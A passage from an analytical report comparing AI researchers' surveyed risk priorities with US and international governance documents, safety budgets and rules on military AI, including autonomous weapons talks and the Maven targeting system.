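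According to Scientific American, Dietterich objects to the wording of some questions because respondents had to assume that machines will eventually outperform people at every task. He thinks almost any answer to such a question could support alarming conclusions. But only one of AI Impacts' four questions about extinction or similarly bad outcomes included that assumption. The other three referred to future or advanced AI in general, and their medians were no lower, so the assumption doesn't seem to have inflated the result.

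Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He objected that the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction, and called such vague ideas a "smokescreen" for more urgent problems. His point about vagueness is stronger than Dietterich's objection. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace acknowledges that she doesn't know what disasters respondents had in mind, and that literal extinction may account for only a small share of their estimates. The data therefore don't fully support headlines about a "5% chance of extinction".

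Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticised the choice of venues, which left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Including them would probably have moved bias up the list, but would have been less likely to displace false information, which had a clear lead.

Grace's defence against the charge of non-response bias includes several pieces of evidence besides the vague invitation and low drop-out rate:

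- Only 10.3% of respondents said that the social impact of smarter-than-human machines was a particular interest of theirs. That is a rough upper limit on the share who work on AI safety.
- In 2022, invitations with different logos, including that of an institute known for its warnings about AI, had similar response rates. Grace admits that this was not a careful experiment.
- People who took their first degrees in Asia were less likely than average to respond, and those who did gave higher risk estimates. Correcting for this would raise the figures.
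- When AI Impacts invited people who ignored the 2024 survey to say why, two of the twelve who replied mentioned objections to research of this kind. Twelve replies from tens of thousands of people are, of course, very weak evidence.

None of this proves that the sample was representative. But even if researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance had been twice as likely to answer as everyone else, they would still make up 23% of the field, compared with 38% of respondents.

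### How respondents' backgrounds change the order

In UCL's survey, women named bias twice as often as men did, but 81% of respondents were men. With equal numbers of men and women, bias would have made up about 6% of answers. That would have moved it from eighth place to fifth if the other shares had stayed the same.

Researchers' answers differed more by whether they believed artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable than by whether they worked for a company. Those who didn't think AGI inevitable named hype about as often as the whole sample named malicious use, but few believers named hype. Believers were more likely to name existential risk, alignment and privacy (5% against 2% for privacy). Company researchers differed less from other researchers, mainly over hype, jobs and the environment.

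If O’Donovan’s UCL team made all 255 possible comparisons, about 13 would pass its test of significance by chance. But the team reports a probability of only 0.00002 that chance would produce a gap as large as the one between believers and others on privacy, and it reports the same figure for company researchers’ answers on hype and the environment. It mentions no comparable splits over malicious use, misuse or misinformation.

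Researchers may also see AI as both very dangerous and very beneficial. Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard (2025) grouped scientists by their pattern of answers about risks and benefits. Bao had done the same in an earlier dissertation, evidently with the same survey. With this method, the analyst has to decide how many groups to use and which answers to include.

| View of AI | Scientists, 2025 analysis | Scientists, 2022 analysis | Public, 2025 analysis |
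|---|---|---|---|
| High risks, high benefits | 40.9% | 41% | 21.2% |
| High benefits, low risks | 20.6% | 23% | 4.4% |
| High risks, low benefits | 9.5% | 21% | 25.3% |
| Middling on both | 28.8% | 9% | 45.9% |
| Low on both | 0.2% | 6% | 3.1% |

The share of sceptics more than halved between the two analyses, so it is a poor guide to scientists' opinions. The largest group, about two fifths of the scientists, hardly changed. Its members expected both high risks and high benefits, so they can look like optimists in one survey and pessimists in another. This helps explain why 87% of UCL's respondents thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, while most of AI Impacts' respondents saw reason for serious concern.

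Concerns about AI also differed by politics. In Bao's 2022 analysis, the sceptics were the most liberal group and followed political news more closely than the supporters did. On a five-point scale, their average concern that AI would worsen racial discrimination was 3.9, compared with 2.4 for supporters. A survey with a larger share of liberal researchers would probably rank bias higher.

### Old answers and new systems

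The large surveys are also old by the standards of AI. Bao's respondents answered in March and April 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Even the Delphi panel finished by the end of November 2025, before the US government suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models and before Amodei wrote that recursive improvement was starting across the industry.

These events could have changed researchers' priorities by leading more of them to believe in AGI. In the AAAI survey, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. If fewer researchers think so now, hype probably ranks lower among their concerns. The effect on concern about existential risk is harder to predict. Only 5% of the UCL respondents who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment. But a researcher who in 2024 considered AGI inevitable might not have expected it until 2070,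 and one who now expects it next year may be much more worried.

### Findings that hold across the surveys

False information ranks high under almost every method, including open answers, ratings, tick lists and even the Delphi panel's severity scale. Its exact rank is less certain than the fact that so many researchers take it seriously.

AI researchers also worry more about what people will do with AI than about AI systems pursuing goals of their own. UCL's misuse group is at least twice as large as its control group, and AI Impacts' respondents ranked five kinds of human misuse or social harm above both scenarios about badly set goals. This finding applies to researchers in general up to 2024, but may not hold for specialists in AI risk or employees of frontier companies.

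Many researchers worry about concentration of power and inequality, but few rank either first. They seldom name these risks in response to open questions, though they rate both as serious or likely when asked about them directly. A survey that allows only one answer will therefore make these risks look less important than most researchers think they are.

Many researchers give existential risk a substantial probability without making it their main worry, and this finding would hold even if response bias were large. The 5% figure is much less certain, because nobody has tested whether researchers would give the same estimate if asked for odds.

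## How can researchers' priorities be compared with what governments do?

Researchers usually compare experts' priorities with governance by counting documents. They collect laws, bills, orders and guidelines on AI, record which risks each one covers, and compare the totals with a ranking of risks. If experts rank a risk near the top and only 3% of the documents mention it, governments may be neglecting it. The largest such study found that US federal documents most often mention security flaws and unreliable AI systems, and rarely mention the concentration of power, which the Delphi panel rated among the most severe risks. However, a document can mention a risk without requiring anyone to address it.

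### AGORA and the Risk Repository

Most of these studies use the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA), which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) launched in mid-2024. *Introducing AGORA*, its founders' paper, says that most earlier collections of AI laws lacked detailed descriptions and that many seemed poorly maintained. The archive now holds more than 1,000 documents, mostly laws, bills and agency papers, along with some standards and company policies.

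The list of risks comes from the 24 categories in the MIT AI Risk Repository. The Delphi panel rated the same categories, which makes the comparison much easier. *The AI risk repository* (2024) draws on 25 peer-reviewed articles, 26 preprints, 15 reports and 8 conference papers, all but five published after 2020, so the categories follow the way recent researchers divide up the subject.

### How a language model coded the documents

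Mylius, Slattery and colleagues used an AI model to read the documents for *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2025). They first compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to code more than 950. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) announced an April 2026 update that extended the work to over 1,000 documents.

For each risk, the model gave each document one of three scores:

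- 1 if the document didn't mention the risk
- 2 if it mentioned the risk briefly, without specific measures
- 3 if it described measures with clear procedures, usually in a paragraph or more

A bill with a one-sentence warning about AI-written malware would score 2 for cyberattacks. If it also set out how an agency should test AI systems for the ability to write malware, it would score 3. The document has to discuss the risk itself, so a bill that creates an oversight board doesn't count as covering "governance failure" unless it explains how oversight might fail.

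Six documents are far too few to establish how often the model makes mistakes, particularly on risks that rarely come up. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the project, warns that the model tends to overestimate coverage in documents full of governance language. Its *MIT AI Governance Map*, based on the archive as of 23 March 2026, adds that the model doesn't identify "governance failure" reliably enough to conclude that it is one of the most covered risks. A systematic check of the coding was still under way when the map came out.

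Such errors matter most for rare risks. If the model wrongly marked 2% of 684 documents as mentioning a risk, it would add about 14 mentions. That would hardly change the total for a common risk, but it would be two thirds of the 21 mentions the model found for concentration of power. Since the model is known to overcount, the true figures for neglected risks are probably even lower.

### Coverage and the Delphi ratings

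*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed results. It analyses the scores for 684 US federal documents, proposed and enacted, whose last major activity was between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. The table compares its counts with the Delphi panel's judgements from late 2025. "Detailed measures" means a score of 3.

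| Risk | Delphi panel | Documents that mention it | Place out of 24 | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Severity 3.49 | 123 (18%) | 9th | 40 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Severity 3.49; most common top concern | 160 or 112 (23% or 16%) | 7th or 10th | 62 or 48 |
| Competitive dynamics | Severity 3.49 | 251 (37%) | 4th | 41 |
| Concentration of power | Severity 3.47; second most common top concern | 21 (3%) | 21st | 1 |
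| False information | Severity 3.44 | 91 (13%) | 11th | 25 |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence | Third most common top concern | 130 (19%) | 8th | 50 |
| Loss of consensus reality | Joint fourth most common top concern | 41 (6%) | 16th | 12 |
| Environmental harm | 12% chance of catastrophe even with mitigations | 38 (6%) | joint 17th | 2 |
| AI misalignment | About 17% chance of catastrophe under business as usual | 38 (6%) | joint 17th | 10 |
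| Inequality and unemployment | 11% chance of catastrophe even with mitigations | 36 (5%) | 20th | 7 |
| Security flaws in AI systems | Outside the top five for severity and concern | 332 (49%) | 1st | 73 |
| Unreliable AI systems | Outside the top five for severity and concern | 261 (38%) | 3rd | 71 |
| Loss of privacy | Outside the top five for severity and concern | 184 (27%) | 5th | 48 |

The weapons and cyberattacks category has two possible figures because Hung and colleagues' appendix swaps its definition with that of fraud. The higher figure is probably right, because it fits the Risk Repository's numbering of the two categories.

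The clearest mismatch is over concentration of power. The panel rated it almost exactly as severe as dangerous capabilities, but only one of the 684 documents contained detailed measures against it. The documents also contain little about inequality and unemployment or environmental harm, though both worried the panel even assuming practical mitigations. The least covered topics are risks from AI systems interacting with one another, which nine documents mention, and the welfare of AI systems, which none mentions.

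Competitive dynamics is the only one of the panel's five most severe risks that is also among the five most mentioned. Even this agreement may be superficial, because only 16% of the documents that mention the risk contain detailed measures, and the model may have counted some documents that urge the United States to win an AI race as well as those that warn of its dangers.

Weapons, dangerous capabilities and false information rank in the middle for how often governance documents mention them, far below security flaws. For every risk, fewer than half of the documents that mention it go into detail. The share is highest for exposure to toxic content, at 17 of 38.

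Hung and colleagues suggest that the most covered risks fit established areas of regulation, such as privacy and computer security, while officials find it harder to agree on who gains and who loses. This is plausible, but counts alone can't confirm it. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports a similar order of coverage for the whole AGORA archive, but this adds little support because most of the archive is the same US federal documents.

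### Vulnerable sectors

Hung and colleagues made their own comparison by economic sector. The Delphi panel had rated how vulnerable 14 sectors were to each risk, from 1 to 5. The team calculated the gap by converting each rating to a scale from 0 to 1 (subtracting 1 and dividing by 4), then subtracting the share of documents on that risk that also mention the sector. If experts rate a sector 5 and 20% of the relevant documents mention it, the gap is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

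A second version of the score multiplies the share of documents by a measure of their detail, which can't fall below 0.1, and takes the square root of the result. If half the documents on a risk mention a sector but none gives any detail, the sector's coverage falls from 0.5 to about 0.22.

On this second score, finance and health care had the largest gaps. The typical expert considered finance "extremely vulnerable" to 17 of the 24 risks, but for each broad group of risks, fewer than 30% of the documents mention finance. By contrast, 61% of all documents mention national security.

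The size of these gaps means little, as the team acknowledges, because a vulnerability rating and a share of documents measure different things. Nobody would expect every document about a risk to mention every vulnerable sector. One of the most striking results, that only 20% of documents on fraud mention finance, is also uncertain. If the team mixed up the labels for fraud and weapons, that figure may describe documents on weapons, and it would be unsurprising if few of those mentioned finance.

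### What the counts hide

Counting documents gives each one the same weight. Hung and colleagues' 684 documents include a section of a flood-forecasting law that lists AI as a possible research topic for fellows at the National Weather Service. That section counts as one document, as does a major executive order. A long law can also count many times. *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA*, from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory, includes among its examples several sections of the same annual defence act, each with its own entry. Dividing defence acts this way probably makes national security look more prominent.

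Many of the documents never became law. The MIT AI Risk Initiative sorted AGORA's contents into binding "hard law" and voluntary "soft law", but its hard law category included bills that had not passed. Of the documents in that category, 43% had been enacted, 46% were defunct and the rest were still under consideration. A failed bill may show what some legislators cared about, but it fails the second and third of the four tests because it binds nobody and isn't in force.

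Enacted laws often require little. ETO studied 147 AI provisions that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Most ordered studies or assessments, funded research and training, brought people together for discussions, or called for further guidelines. Very few set performance requirements for AI systems. One typical provision requires the Coast Guard to report every two years on how uncrewed vessels affect its missions.

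The archive also leaves out most older laws. ETO's *Documentation* says that AGORA excludes laws of general application, including civil rights law, securities regulation and the law on compensation for injuries. A bank that used AI to refuse loans to Black customers would break American anti-discrimination law, whether or not any AI document covered it. This is a strong reason not to read the results for finance and health care as a failure of governance, because both industries already follow many general rules. It is a weaker reason for risks such as misalignment, which older laws were not written to address.

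AGORA's bias toward US documents further limits the comparison. The Delphi panel was international and wasn't asked specifically about US policy, so its ratings could differ from the priorities in federal documents even if other governments were addressing the same risks.

### Scoring enforcement and readiness

Some researchers have scored governance with more attention to whether rules are enforced. *Most AI governance doesn't govern* scored 21 prominent laws, declarations and company policies against a list of 29 risks, from 0 for no mention to 3 for provisions backed by penalties, audits or other enforcement. When the risks were grouped into eight areas, 58% of the combinations of document and area had no mention, 30% had a mention but no working provision, 10% had provisions without enforcement, and 2% had provisions with enforcement.

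Economic risks had the lowest average score (0.30), which matches the gap in the federal documents. Alignment and control had the highest (1.04), although just 6% of Hung and colleagues' documents mention misalignment. This difference is probably because the writer chose the scored documents partly for their relevance to frontier AI and included safety policies from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic's policy scored 2.3 for alignment and control, compared with 1.3 for the EU's AI Act. Company policies aren't governance action, and leaving them out would lower the average for alignment and control. The scores are also one person's judgement, though the writer published the passages behind them.

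A different approach is to assess governments' ability to act. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by a largely Chinese team with international contributors, graded 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to the end of August 2026. Most countries did relatively well at setting up institutions but worse at testing AI systems, checking compliance and holding people accountable. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses. These grades are more informative than a document count about whether governments could enforce a rule. But they don't show which risks governments put first, and they exclude military AI.

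### Environmental harm and the four tests

Environmental harm is a useful test case because researchers and experts disagreed so much about it. Only about 1% of respondents in the UCL survey named it as their main worry, while the Delphi panel gave it a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 even with practical mitigations. Saeri and colleagues report that 34 panellists claimed expertise in it, fewer than for any other risk. The study's severity scale described an environmental catastrophe as devastation across a continent or global ecological collapse. That probability seems very high for such an outcome, so some panellists may have been thinking of financial losses above $100 billion instead.

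One way to compare researchers' priorities with what governments do is to check whether rules cover each risk. A collection of AI documents can make environmental harm look more neglected than it is, because the most relevant rules are usually about data centres or the environment in general. In Hung and colleagues' collection, 38 documents mention environmental harm and two describe detailed measures. Such a collection would normally leave out the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023, which applies whether or not a data centre runs AI. The directive requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy and water use every year. Those above one megawatt must also reuse their waste heat unless they can show that it isn't feasible. The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to document the energy that each model consumes.

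These rules are binding, but they mostly require companies to measure and disclose. An operator can double its electricity use and still comply, as long as it reports the increase. The reporting duties are in force. Data centres first had to report in 2024, and the AI Act's duty has applied to new models since August 2025. How the directive is enforced is harder to judge because each member state sets its own penalties.

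In the United States, large projects can come under older environmental laws. MINT Research's *Regulation, Institutions, and Political Economy* (2026) describes a data centre that SB Energy plans to build on about 2,700 acres in Ohio, next to a federal nuclear site. The project's May 2026 application for an Army Corps of Engineers permit triggered a review under the National Environmental Policy Act and a consultation about the northern long-eared bat, a protected species.

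This law is in force and binds the Corps, but it requires the agency to study environmental effects, not to choose the least harmful option. It applies only to federal decisions, such as permits, so a data centre that needs none may avoid a review. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centres, partly by finding ways to exempt these projects from full environmental reviews.

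Environmental harm therefore does better on the four tests than the document count suggests, particularly in Europe. But none of these rules limits how much electricity or water AI may use in total. If the panel was worried about the industry's overall growth, better reporting alone will do little to reduce the risk.

### Public spending

Budgets are another measure of governments' priorities, because governments have limited money to divide among competing uses. Several governments fund institutes that test advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities and study how to make AI safer. These institutes' early budgets were small compared with other public spending on AI.

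Canada offers the simplest comparison because its 2024 federal budget announced safety spending and other AI spending together. The budget included C$2.4 billion for AI, of which C$50 million, about 2%, was for a new AI safety institute. Most of the rest was for computing power. In the 2024 fiscal year, the US Congress allowed up to $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), while the Defense Department requested $1.8 billion for AI.

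Britain has spent much more on its institute, now called the AI Security Institute. The government provided £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became the institute, and by 2025 the institute's annual budget had reached about £66 million. Much of its work is on AI's ability to help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. British spending matches the Delphi panel's concern about dangerous capabilities better than the American document counts do.

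A small share of the budget doesn't necessarily mean a low priority, because a team of researchers can test many AI models for far less than a supercomputer costs. Comparing spending on different risks would be more informative, but an institute's total budget doesn't show how much goes to each. Some relevant spending is also in other agencies' budgets. For example, a competition authority that investigates a large AI company is addressing the concentration of power, but its costs are unlikely to be counted as AI safety spending.

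## Do the rules on military AI match researchers' concern?

Most AI researchers object to colleagues working on weapons that select and fire on targets on their own, but no treaty specifically covers them. The European Union's AI Act exempts military systems, US policy allows autonomous weapons that pass an internal review, and in November 2026 a UN conference put off deciding whether new rules will be binding. The general laws of war apply to military AI, but governments rarely enforce them against their own forces.

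### What researchers say about weapons work

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked researchers whether they supported or opposed others in their country working on three military uses of AI. Each respondent rated two of the three uses from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support). Those who opposed a use then said what they would do if their own organisation decided to work on it.

| Military use | Mean answer | Strongly oppose | Opponents who would do nothing |
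|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | −1.3 | 58% | under 1% |
| Surveillance tools for intelligence agencies | −0.3 | 20% | 4% |
| Military logistics | 0.5 | 6% | 8% |

Among respondents who opposed work on autonomous weapons, 75% said they would avoid the project themselves and 42% said they would resign or threaten to. Those who would resign or threaten to made up 31% of all respondents, which implies that about three quarters opposed the work at least somewhat. A quarter of all respondents said they would speak out to the media or online.

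Promises like these are easy to make in a survey, but researchers have sometimes acted on them. In 2018, about 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's part in Project Maven, a Defense Department programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google didn't renew the contract. A year later, 59% of Zhang and colleagues' respondents supported that decision and 9% opposed it. Employees' influence has since weakened. In February 2025, Google dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons, and no mass resignation followed.

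Researchers also trust armed forces less than the public does. Those working in the United States rated their trust in the US military to shape AI in the public interest at 0.73 out of 3, while the American public rated theirs at 1.56. Researchers trusted the UN more than the public did, at 1.74 versus 1.06. American voters may therefore see less need than researchers do for international limits on US forces.

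The 2019 answers are good evidence of a moral objection but weaker evidence that researchers consider the issue a priority, since treaties on autonomous weapons ranked only midway down the same survey's list of issues. They also predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which may have made some researchers more willing to work on defence.

More recent evidence is less detailed. In 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL asked researchers how governments should change their funding for different areas of AI. The researchers clearly favored health care and education, and were much less enthusiastic about military AI. They may object to weapons, or believe that armies already have enough money.

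### What national security practitioners say

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, surveyed 111 national security practitioners between 30 April and 15 July 2026. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma et al., 2026) reports that 87% had worked for the US government and that the median respondent had ten years of government experience. Respondents ranked AI speeding up decisions beyond human command as the top military risk. Among threats to national security in general, 72% put adversaries' misuse of AI, for example to make biological or cyber weapons, in their top three.

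In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), 96% of respondents wanted people, not AI, to make any decision to use nuclear weapons. More than a third called the lack of international norms for military AI "extremely concerning", and nobody gave any other risk that rating. This lopsided result may partly reflect the question's design.

Forty-two specialists in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons also answered questions about nuclear risks. Two risks were each included in the top three risks of 62% of them: mistaken or ambiguous recommendations from AI, and "automation bias" (trusting a machine too readily) when time is short.

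The practitioners were not a random sample, and the Future of Life Institute, which funded the survey, campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons. But people who have spent years in the US government are unlikely to be hostile to its armed forces, so their worry about missing norms is less likely to reflect distrust of the military. Unlike the researchers, they mostly assumed that militaries would use AI, and they saw decision support (software that helps commanders choose what to do) as one of the largest opportunities for military AI.

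Survey respondents also estimated the risk of a catastrophe in which AI causes at least 10 million deaths, and said how much of that risk they would accept for the sake of American leadership in AI. Of those who answered both questions, 61% put the risk at or above the level they would accept.

### The European exemption and American policy

The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public agency or a private company runs them. If a company sells the same image-recognition system to an army and a police force, the Act still covers the police's use of it. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened to European and other governments for signature in 2024, also leaves out national defence.

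The Act's preamble gives two reasons for the exemption: national security is the responsibility of member states, and international law is the more appropriate framework for regulating lethal force. The second reason is less convincing because governments have not agreed on international rules for AI in weapons.

In the United States, the main rule is Defense Department Directive 3000.09. Its 2023 version requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review and approve most weapons that can select and engage targets on their own, before development and again before use in the field. Some defensive systems are exempt, such as human-supervised guns that shoot down incoming missiles, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews for urgent military need.

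The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. It binds the department's staff, but the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. Outsiders also have few ways to check how strictly officials apply it.

American policy on nuclear weapons is closer to what the practitioners wanted. Congress declared in its defence act for 2025 that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither statement is a treaty or sets up inspections.

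### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

In 2023 states asked a Group of Governmental Experts to work out what an agreement on lethal autonomous weapons systems might contain. The group's *Rolling text* (2025) provisionally describes such a system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. According to a United Nations transcript, the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called the agreed definition a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

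Those talks were supposed to start after the CCW's review conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (Farge, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, 2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already governs the technology (Jurist, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026).

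*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal weakened overnight. Supporters of a treaty first gave up the word "protocol" and accepted "instrument", which might or might not be binding. At about two in the morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but Farge also reports Russian objections and hours of argument over a few words.

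The conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft the instrument. States will not decide its legal form until the drafting ends. The conference's Swiss president called this a "significant step forward", with some justification, because governments have now agreed to produce a text and not only to discuss one. But Russia and the United States can still veto a binding version in 2028, and the new mandate gives them no reason to change their minds.

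### Votes and declarations

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so its votes measure support better than the CCW's consensus decisions do, though its resolutions on weapons don't bind states. In 2024 it adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, and Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against, according to the United Nations. *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, and the United States joined the opponents.

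The 2025 resolution called on CCW members to complete the elements of an instrument with a view to future negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. In October 2026, 163 states supported another resolution, according to the campaign's *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Support has been broad and steady, but it hasn't changed the positions of the countries whose agreement a CCW protocol needs.

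Nuclear-armed states have also resisted UN action on AI in nuclear command systems. In 2025, a General Assembly committee approved a resolution on the risks of this use of AI by 118 votes to 9. France, Israel, North Korea and Russia were among those against, the United Nations reported. A government may object to the resolution's wording or to outside scrutiny of its arsenal, so a vote against it does not mean the government wants machines to launch missiles.

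Several governments have tried political declarations instead. In 2023 the United States launched a declaration on responsible military use of AI and autonomy, which more than fifty countries endorsed. It calls for legal reviews of weapons, careful testing, and the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. A separate series of summits, REAIM, produced a call to action in The Hague in 2023 and a more detailed "blueprint" in Seoul in 2024. About sixty countries endorsed the Seoul text, including the United States but not China. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United States nor China did.

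The table applies the four tests to each kind of rule.

| Rule | Does it cover military AI? | Does it bind? | Is it in force? | Has an authority enforced it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws of war | Yes, as part of warfare in general | Yes | Yes | Rarely, and mostly against a state's own soldiers |
| EU AI Act | Not if the use is exclusively military | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
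| US Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Within the department, with waivers | Yes | Little public evidence |
| CCW instrument | Probably autonomous weapons | Undecided | No | No |
| UN resolutions and political declarations | Yes | No | Not applicable | No mechanism |

### Maven and the school in Minab

Much military AI falls outside rules on autonomous weapons. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, for example, the US military used Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven helped it strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike during the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, in southern Iran.

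The deaths and the military's use of Maven are established, but the part AI played in choosing the school is not. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and excessive reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

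Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June, The Next Web reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. He also said that a human makes the final decision. But that human may not catch an error. An officer who has to approve hundreds of targets in a day may have only minutes to check each one, and may not know that an image or a database entry is years old.

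John Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, wrote the foreword to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' report with the head of IST. They made a related point about the Pentagon's experience, writing that "the algorithms fail exactly where the data is dirtiest". If the reports about Minab are right, better software alone might not have saved the school, but a slower process with more checks might have.

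Few of the rules on military AI would cover a system like Maven, which recommends targets for a person to approve. The CCW group's definition concerns weapons that engage targets without human intervention. Directive 3000.09 also governs weapons, not software that recommends targets. The AI Act would exempt a purely military system even if a European army used it.

The laws of war apply, and they require commanders to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military and to call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target isn't. But an honest mistake is not necessarily a war crime, and the American armed forces investigate their own conduct. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court, so the court normally could not prosecute crimes on Iranian soil unless one of them accepted its authority.

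The survey evidence also doesn't cover Maven well, because Zhang and colleagues asked about autonomous weapons, surveillance and logistics but not about software that recommends targets. The closest question was about Google's withdrawal from the original Maven project. A majority supported the withdrawal, though support was lower than opposition to work on autonomous weapons. Researchers may consider decision support less objectionable because a person remains in charge. The IST specialists' worry about automation bias is a reason to doubt how much having a person in charge protects civilians.

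### Limits that companies set

AI companies have sometimes tried to set limits where governments have not. Anthropic's contract with the Defense Department barred using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. When Anthropic refused to drop its two limits, he gave it until 27 February to agree.

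Amodei wrote that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that today's AI is not reliable enough to power them. He offered to work with the department on making it more reliable. The department replied that it had no interest in either of the uses Anthropic wanted to bar, and that a supplier should not decide how the military carries out lawful operations.

On 27 February, the day before the war began, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave some of them six months to switch. Hegseth then declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, a label the government normally reserves for firms linked to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation under another law.

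OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on the day of Trump's order. It said its models would not direct autonomous weapons, and that running the models only in the cloud would make such use harder because these weapons usually need onboard software. But the contract language OpenAI published forbids this use only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Since Directive 3000.09 lets the department approve autonomous weapons, the clause adds little to existing policy. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over the agreement.

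The department's argument has some merit, because voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. It would be stronger if Congress had passed a law on what the military may do with AI. Without such a law, "any lawful use" allows nearly everything that the laws of war and the department's own policy do not forbid. A company's limits are also fragile, since the department can punish a supplier that insists on them or buy from a competitor.

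### The arguments over binding limits

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for restraint in a joint statement in August 2026. They warned that the world was close to crossing a "moral red line", the targeting of people by machines, as The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* reported. They had made a similar appeal in 2023, and ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* quotes them as saying that the risks have since "intensified".

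The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* makes the practical argument that someone who launches an autonomous weapon often won't know exactly who or what it will strike. That makes it hard for a commander to judge beforehand whether an attack is lawful, and hard for a court to hold anyone responsible afterwards. Governments also worry that if two armies rely on systems that respond to each other within seconds, a false alarm could start a battle before either side's leaders know about it.

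Opponents of binding rules answer that restraint only works if rivals share it. Jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, so drones that can finish an attack without it give an army an advantage. Governments may also abandon limits when they feel threatened. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all of which border Russia, have left the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines.

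Limits on autonomous weapons are harder to verify than limits on missiles, which inspectors can count. A software update could let a drone that once needed a pilot's approval attack by itself. CCW members banned blinding lasers in 1995 without any inspections, and states have largely kept to the ban. But blinding lasers offered armies little that other weapons did not, whereas autonomy may decide who wins a drone war. A treaty without inspections would still give soldiers, engineers and courts a standard to cite, but it would be much weaker protection against a government determined to cheat.

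Some defenders of autonomous weapons expect them to spare civilians, because machines don't panic or seek revenge and may aim more accurately than people. This is plausible for targets that sensors can recognise easily, such as incoming missiles or warships at sea, but much less plausible for people, since a machine would have to tell whether somebody is fighting, fleeing or trying to surrender. Accuracy also doesn't help when the target itself is a mistake, as the school was.

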